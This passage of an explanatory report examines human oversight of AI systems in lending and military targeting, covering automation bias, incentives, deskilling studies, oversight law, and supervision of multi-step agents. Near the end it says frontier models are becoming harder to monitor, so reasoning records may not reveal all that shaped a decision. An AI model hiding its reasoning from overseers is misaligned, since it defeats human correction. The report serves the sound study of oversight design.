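Separate judgments therefore produced more correct decisions but left more AI errors uncorrected. Accuracy rose by about 10 points when the AI was right and fell by about 12 when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the rule raised accuracy overall. It would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong AI answer were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. An organisation would also have to pay a second person to review between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task.

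### Payment and planted errors

People may check more carefully if they are paid for accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure film details and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose an AI and questions for which the advice was almost always wrong.

In one of their experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Among people with access to AI, payment raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16% and reduced the number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, on average. But people without AI got about 28% right even without this payment. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%.

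Payment also made people slightly more willing to admit they didn't know. The share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8% with AI available, and from 32% to 41% without it. An intelligence analyst who can ask a chatbot may similarly be less likely to report that the evidence is inconclusive, even if a wrong answer would harm her career.

#### Why better AI makes payment more expensive

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that paying for accuracy becomes impractical as AI improves. Suppose that checking a file takes effort that a loan officer values at $40, and catches half of the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability *p*, checking raises her chance of a correct decision by *p*/2. To make checking worth the effort, the bank must pay her at least $80/*p* for each correct decision, which is $800 if the model is 90% accurate and $8,000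 if it is 99% accurate.

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to maintain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. More complicated payment rules can slow this increase but not prevent it.

Their solution is to plant errors. The bank gives the officer a deliberately wrong recommendation in, say, 5% of files and pays her a bonus for each one she corrects. She has a 2.5% chance of earning the bonus on any file she checks, so a bonus of $1,600 covers her effort. The average cost is $40 per file, however accurate the model is. A bonus for catching the model's real errors could work too, but the bank would first have to know which recommendations were wrong.

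Staff would have to prepare the planted cases and make sure no planted error led to a real loan or strike. The cases would also have to look genuine, or officers would learn to check only the tests. Frequent planted errors could also make people reject good advice. The theory leaves out this risk because it assumes that checking never spoils a correct decision. Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations, which don't show how people would respond.

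### Feedback and learning

People can learn when to trust an AI if they find out whether it was right, but most experiments don't give them that chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session with no practice. Only ten included groups that were told the correct answer after each case (outcome feedback).

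| What participants received | Effects | Synergy, *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, with or without explanations | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| No feedback, with or without explanations | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback and explanations | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback may work by teaching people which of the model's explanations to trust. For example, a loan officer might learn that her model is often wrong when it recommends refusing nurses because they changed jobs recently. Without feedback, the same explanation could persuade her to refuse good borrowers.

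The evidence that feedback and explanations together produce synergy is weak, since the interval for that group includes zero. The evidence is stronger that people with explanations do better if they also receive feedback, with an estimated difference of 0.60 and an interval from 0 to 0.94. But no study randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that provided it may have had easier tasks or more useful AI. Berger and colleagues controlled for other study features one at a time and found effects in the same direction, but they call their results correlational.

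In Marusich's experiment, explanations didn't make participants more accurate than predictions alone, even though participants learned the correct answer after each of 20 decisions. Twenty decisions may have been too few, or the explanations may have contained nothing that distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. Berger and colleagues found in three studies with detailed data that people learned to follow a better AI over time only if they had informative signals. This fits the dots experiment, where participants could learn something useful from the confidence scores.

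Useful feedback is also hard to get in lending and targeting. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and an army may never learn who was in a vehicle it destroyed. Staff could instead practise on old cases with known outcomes, though these may not resemble the next recession or war.

### Training

The cadet experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways, including their skill at recognising aircraft. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* nevertheless presents the experiment as evidence that training works. It credits efforts such as West Point's choice of "The Human and the Machine" as a special academic focus for 2024–25. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more cautious than the headline and told Defense One that training "could be effective".

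The trial of physicians in Pakistan can't show whether training helps either, because they had all taken the same course on AI. These studies give little guidance on how much training people need or what it should cover. A good test of training would include both right and wrong AI advice, to show whether the training improves judgment or merely makes people more sceptical.

### Evidence from working lenders and soldiers

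The best evidence for most of the remedies above comes from studies of members of the public. Explanations are an exception, since they helped evaluators at an Asian microlender who also had extensive information about the applicant. More detailed intelligence also changed the choices of Israeli military personnel, though not necessarily for the better. The evidence on incentives from the Chinese lender is unclear, because the company reorganised its departments at about the same time as it changed how it evaluated its officers.

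The experiments on confidence scores and forced pauses recruited people online, and Yin's planted errors have been tested only in simulations. None of these studies shows how a remedy would affect a credit officer with 50 files to finish or an analyst under fire. A bank could find out fairly cheaply by randomly assigning a remedy to some officers and testing everyone on old loans, and an army could do the same in exercises.

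### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI for a long time may become worse at the work it does for them, and so less able to catch its errors. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring this as the change in a person's performance without AI, divided by the time between tests. If a loan officer's accuracy without AI falls from 80% to 70% in a year, her drift by this measure is −10 percentage points a year.

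Measuring only the team's accuracy can hide the loss. If the officer accepts the same shares of right and wrong advice as before, her drop to 70% reduces the team's accuracy from 88% to 84.5%. But if the model improves from 90% to 96% in the same year, the team's accuracy is still about 88%. The bank would see no change, even though its officer had become much less useful as a check on the model.

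#### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

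In examinations without AI, this share fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after (95% interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 points). The doctors were experienced, so the result was alarming. If they had come to depend on the AI, they would miss more growths whenever it was unavailable.

But the study compared two periods without a control group of centres that had no AI, so something else may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors busier. In the later period, examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved without AI in the earlier period. Either the doctors lost more skill than the AI could replace, or other changes, such as different patients or a heavier workload, lowered detection both with and without AI.

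Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully. Introducing AI at randomly chosen centres, and later withdrawing it from some of them, would help distinguish between these explanations.

#### Students who practised with GPT-4

The causal evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without GPT-4, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI.

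A second version of the chatbot used hints prepared by teachers and avoided giving away the answer. Students who had it did 127% better on practice problems and about as well as the control group on the exam. So the harm depended on how students used AI, and the second design largely avoided it.

This experiment shows that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill, which is different from losing one they already have. The result is therefore more relevant to a trainee loan officer than to one with 20 years' experience. If junior staff let a model write their credit reports, the bank may eventually have no senior staff who can judge those reports.

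#### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Aviation has used automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

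Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that staying engaged helps preserve skills, but the researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots, so those who daydreamed may always have been weaker. With only 16 pilots, the study was also too small to show how quickly skills fade. The mental tasks are the closer comparison for loan officers and intelligence analysts, whose work is mostly judgment.

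#### Practice without AI

Regular work without AI could preserve people's skills and reveal whether they are declining. In the lending example, an officer who judged 100 of the 1,000 real applications without the model would make about eight more mistakes than she would with its advice. Practicing on old loans with known outcomes would avoid those mistakes in real decisions and take only her time. It would also let the bank measure her accuracy on applicants who went on to default, who would rarely appear among a good model's approvals.

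## Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

A loan officer who keeps her skills through regular practice can still fail to stop a model's mistakes if she has three minutes for each file, or if her manager expects her to approve whatever the model recommends. Laws and military policies that require a human in the loop assume that this person will prevent harm the AI would otherwise cause. That argument depends on five premises:

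1. The person has enough time, and information that doesn't come from the AI.
2. She can recognise when the AI is wrong.
3. She is willing to intervene.
4. She has the authority and the means to do so.
5. Her interventions make the outcome better.

A reviewer stops an AI error only if she has the time and information to catch it, recognises it, is willing to act and is able to stop it. Even if each condition holds for 80% of the errors that met the previous ones, she stops only 41% of all errors (0.8⁴).

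### Evidence for the premises

Human reviewers sometimes have too little time. When a Patriot unit shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to the American policy group ARI. More time helps little if the reviewer's information contains the same mistake as the AI's, as the outdated database did in Minab.

Several separate sources can still mislead a human decision-maker. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved, but Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed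 the outcome. He opposes letting such software make the decision.

Evidence on whether people recognise algorithms' errors is mixed. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by a tool that scores families for risk.

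The premise with the least direct evidence is that people will intervene when they notice an error. Most experiments record only whether a person accepted wrong advice, not whether they missed the error or noticed it and said nothing. An analyst who notices an error may have a reason to stay silent, because anyone who holds up a strike may have to explain why a launcher escaped, while anyone who approves it can point to the system's recommendation.

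Formal authority is more common. American judges, for example, are free to ignore the risk scores they receive. But a person with authority also needs to know what her commands will do. After the Tornado incident, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. ARI recounts that an officer then ordered launchers to "ready" status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. It shot down a friendly aircraft, the second of two lost to Patriot units.

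Human intervention can also make things worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, so the automatic system started backup pumps. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and thought there was too much water, so they shut the pumps off. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

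Green finds a milder form of the problem in American courts. Judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The additional detentions may be justified, since a judge may know something the score leaves out, but the racial difference is hard to defend. Green's evidence predates 2022 and mostly concerns older prediction tools. In some of the lending studies, by contrast, people with information the model lacked improved its decisions.

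### When a good reviewer lowers accuracy

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of a model's decisions. She catches half of its errors, but she also overturns 4% of its correct decisions.

| Model's accuracy | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Correct decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 914 |
| 95% | 25 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 937 |
| 99% | 5 of 10 | 40 of 990 | 955 |

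The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. She improves the weakest model, but she reduces the accuracy of the best one from 99% to 95.5%, because it gives her few errors to catch and many correct decisions to spoil. If *A* is the model's accuracy, *c* the share of errors she catches and *v* the share of correct decisions she overturns, then

change in accuracy = *c*(1 − *A*) − *vA*

At these rates, her review raises accuracy only if the model is less than about 93% accurate. Reviewing the 99% model's decisions could still be worthwhile if letting an AI error through does more than about eight times as much harm as overturning a correct decision.

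### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can cause harm even when the reviewer causes none. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy the wording of the "solely" rules by having someone sign off on every decision, and none of the seven policies that call for "meaningful" involvement defines "meaningful".

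Green argues that rules requiring human oversight give officials and the public a false sense of security, so governments adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have to fix or reject. His main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges, when sentencing, to consider scores from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required judges to use their discretion, and it upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

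Some guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This could push reviewers to disagree for the sake of it. If a model is right in 990 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer has to disagree in 50, she must overturn at least 40 correct decisions, even if she catches all ten errors.

Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. The agency should bear this burden of proof, since the presence of a reviewer is not evidence that she improves decisions. His claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems is less certain. He shows that institutions cite human review when they defend their algorithms, but not that they would have rejected those algorithms without it. Public approval would be difficult for classified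 targeting software, although a legislative committee could review the evidence in private.

#### Who takes the blame

Elish is concerned with who gets blamed after an accident. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The crumple zone in a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the person's expense.

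After Three Mile Island, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and the designers had not included a gauge the operators needed.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that made the software blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the software was wrong 96% of the time, and he and other leaders had chosen to use it.

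The person closest to an error sometimes deserves some of the blame. The Detroit investigators could have looked for other evidence, and the analyst in the Chinese-ship incident could have checked the original documents. But blaming only that person is unfair, especially when they had no realistic chance to prevent the error.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

One defence of human oversight is that someone must answer for the decision. Kahn warns that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, but also expects armed forces to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems much as they do when a ship runs aground. Ramos immediately told his commander that the mistaken order was his responsibility, which was reasonable because he had made the decision himself. An analyst who must approve a target every 20 seconds has much less control, so accountability should extend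 to whoever set that pace.

People affected by a decision may also want a human to reconsider it. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give them that right. He objects that people must be harmed before they can appeal, and that many lack the time or knowledge to do so. But appeals can direct a reviewer to the cases where the model is more likely to be wrong. In the lending example, the model refuses 260 applicants, of whom 80 would have repaid. Suppose half of those 80 appeal, along with a tenth of the 180 who would have defaulted. The officer then reads 58 appeals, and the model was wrong in 40 of them, or 69%, compared with 10% of all its decisions. Applicants can also give her information the model never had. Someone killed in a mistaken strike can't appeal, so this argument is much stronger for lending than for targeting.

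Others believe that people should make certain decisions even if software is more accurate. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand says "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Evidence about error rates can't refute this view, but the view applies only if a person actually makes the decision. A quick signature can make a decision seem more legitimate than it is. Similarly, the German bank's customers followed advice more readily when they knew a banker was involved.

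Ramos also argues that soldiers infer intentions while AI only matches patterns, for example when a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He thinks more data and computing power won't close this gap in close combat. However, his own mistake shows that human judgment also fails there, and his argument is not a test of how soldiers compare with current AI.

#### Rare disasters

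The best practical argument for human review is that a model can be accurate on average and still make a disastrous error. Suppose a bank's model decides 10,000 loan applications a year, and one of them is a fraud that would cost the bank $5 million. Reviewing every file costs $400,000 in staff time, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 100 good borrowers, which costs another $100,000 in lost profit. If she has a 50% chance of catching the fraud, the bank gains a net $2 million a year on average, even though her review makes the decisions less accurate by about one percentage point.

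The reviewer needs only a 10% chance of catching the fraud for the bank to break even. But inattentive reviewers are likely to miss this kind of fraud, because they may read thousands of legitimate files before reaching a fraudulent one. The bank would need decades of its own records to measure how often she succeeds, but it could find out sooner by planting realistic fake frauds among the files.

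### What the rules require

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk civilian AI, including credit assessment | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | No standard for effective oversight |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Doesn't cover software that recommends targets |
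| Political Declaration on military AI | Military uses of AI and autonomy | Voluntary commitments by states | Not legally binding |
| UN talks | Lethal autonomous weapons | No binding rules yet | No agreed definition |

#### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people by biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could be especially serious.

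Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that Article 14 requires only awareness of automation bias, and that people who know about a bias may still have it. The article also places the duty on the company that supplies the system, although automation bias depends partly on conditions at the organisation that uses it. For example, a supplier can warn loan officers about overreliance, but the bank decides whether they review 20 files a day or 200. The Act does separately require the bank to choose competent overseers.

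Enforcement will be difficult too. To prove that an officer relied too much on a model, a regulator may need to know what the right decision was, but nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards for effective oversight remain hard to set. A test could give officers old applications with known outcomes and measure both the errors they catch and the correct decisions they overturn. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias.

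The rules for credit assessment and hiring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*.

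#### The US directive

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* determines which weapons need additional review. As Lawfare explains, it does not ban any, although many people believe it does. Senior officials must approve new kinds of autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must also approve a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it outside what they originally approved.

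The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no formal definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. For example, suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one or whether a person must make a new decision.

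The more serious gap concerns decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive covers weapons but not software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. The Maven Smart System therefore falls outside it, even though its recommendations can determine which targets a commander considers. The EU's Act excludes military AI as well, so a model that scores loans in Europe will face more specific oversight rules than one that ranks targets for either side's armed forces. (The law of war still applies to the resulting strikes.)

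The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want it to cover decision-support systems, with a named person accountable for each engagement and a careful review of every AI-generated target at each stage. Reviewing 1,000 targets four times each, at 15 minutes per review, would occupy 100 analysts for a ten-hour day. A large military could do that, but it would have to work more slowly or hire more staff. Naming one accountable person could also create a moral crumple zone unless she can slow the process down.

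NOTUS reports that a 2026 defence bill in Congress would write parts of the directive into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. But the bill does not specify what human judgment should involve.

#### International commitments

According to Kahn, both the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, and the draft text from the UN talks mention automation bias. This suggests governments recognise that a human operator alone is not a sufficient safeguard, but neither text is binding.

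In 2013, the countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but as of July that year, Just Security reported only modest progress, partly because countries disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A treaty might not cover systems like Maven if it applied only to weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

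### Would a minimum decision time help?

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond immediately would be exempt.

The five-second figure comes partly from a laboratory study of how quickly drivers understand a traffic scene when they take over from an automated car. ARI concludes that people understand almost nothing in less than about three seconds and keep improving until about seven. But recognising a car in the next lane is easier than working out whether a truck is carrying a missile or a crane. ARI calls five seconds a minimum that cannot guarantee meaningful oversight.

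The rule would not have prevented the failures described in this report. The Patriot operators already had about as much time as the rule requires, and Patriot would probably be exempt as a defensive system. The officers who described Lavender spent about 20 seconds on each target, four times the proposed minimum. In Minab, the main problem was an outdated record, and another five seconds of review would not have corrected it.

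A stronger argument for the rule is that it would make human approval the default and force commanders to justify exceptions. For systems that recommend targets, it would be more useful to limit how many targets one analyst may approve in an hour, or to require evidence from a source the AI didn't use.

ARI also wants developers to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon buys it. This could help reviewers know when to be suspicious. For example, ARI recounts that Maven's image recognition, trained mainly on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, initially worked poorly in Ukraine.

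### Supervising agents that work for hours

So far, the reviewer has had one recommendation to accept or reject. An AI agent can instead carry out a task with many steps. To prepare a business loan, it might read 50 documents, email the borrower's accountant, build a financial forecast and draft a contract. The agent saves little time if a loan officer has to watch every step, so she needs to decide what to check and when.

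Even a very reliable agent will sometimes make serious mistakes in long tasks. If each of 200 steps has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, and the errors are independent, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one.

One approach is for the agent to ask permission before it acts. Suppose it asks 40 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful. The officer will see a harmful request about once every 12 or 13 working days, after hundreds of harmless ones. She may well start approving requests without reading them, or change the settings so that the agent stops asking. It would be better for the agent to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting records, because two requests a day are more likely to get her attention than 40.

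Reviewers can also check a random sample of an agent's work, which is a good way to find common problems but a poor way to stop rare disasters. If an agent has a flaw that affects 2% of loan files, a random check of 100 files has an 87% chance of including at least one affected file. But if the agent takes one disastrous step in 10,000, a random check of 5% of the steps has only a 5% chance of including it.

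The officer can also check the finished work, for example by comparing the agent's figures with the borrower's bank statements or recalculating the loan payments. This works well when the answer is easier to check than to produce. But it won't reveal a harmful step that left no trace in the result, such as emailing the borrower's confidential accounts to the wrong person.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that effective human review is hard to achieve. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an improved display, but it did not make people meaningfully more accurate at reviewing an agent's work. Faros AI data on software developers suggest that checking can take up much of the time that AI saves.

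Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping a readable record of the AI's reasoning so that people can audit it. This would help, but frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so the record may not show everything that influenced a decision.

Military agents raise the same problems with higher stakes. Just Security cites what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and says it is unclear how the Pentagon's rules would classify these agents. A commander might approve a plan in the morning that the agent has revised many times by the afternoon. Her approval would still formally count as human judgment unless the rules specified which changes required her to decide again.

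The power to stop an agent, which Article 14 requires for high-risk systems, can prevent only the actions the agent hasn't yet taken. If an agent has already sent 500 wrongful refusals, stopping it won't withdraw them. A bank could hold the letters for a day so that an officer can check a sample before they go out. An army can also delay a strike on a building, but no review can undo the strike once the missile hits.
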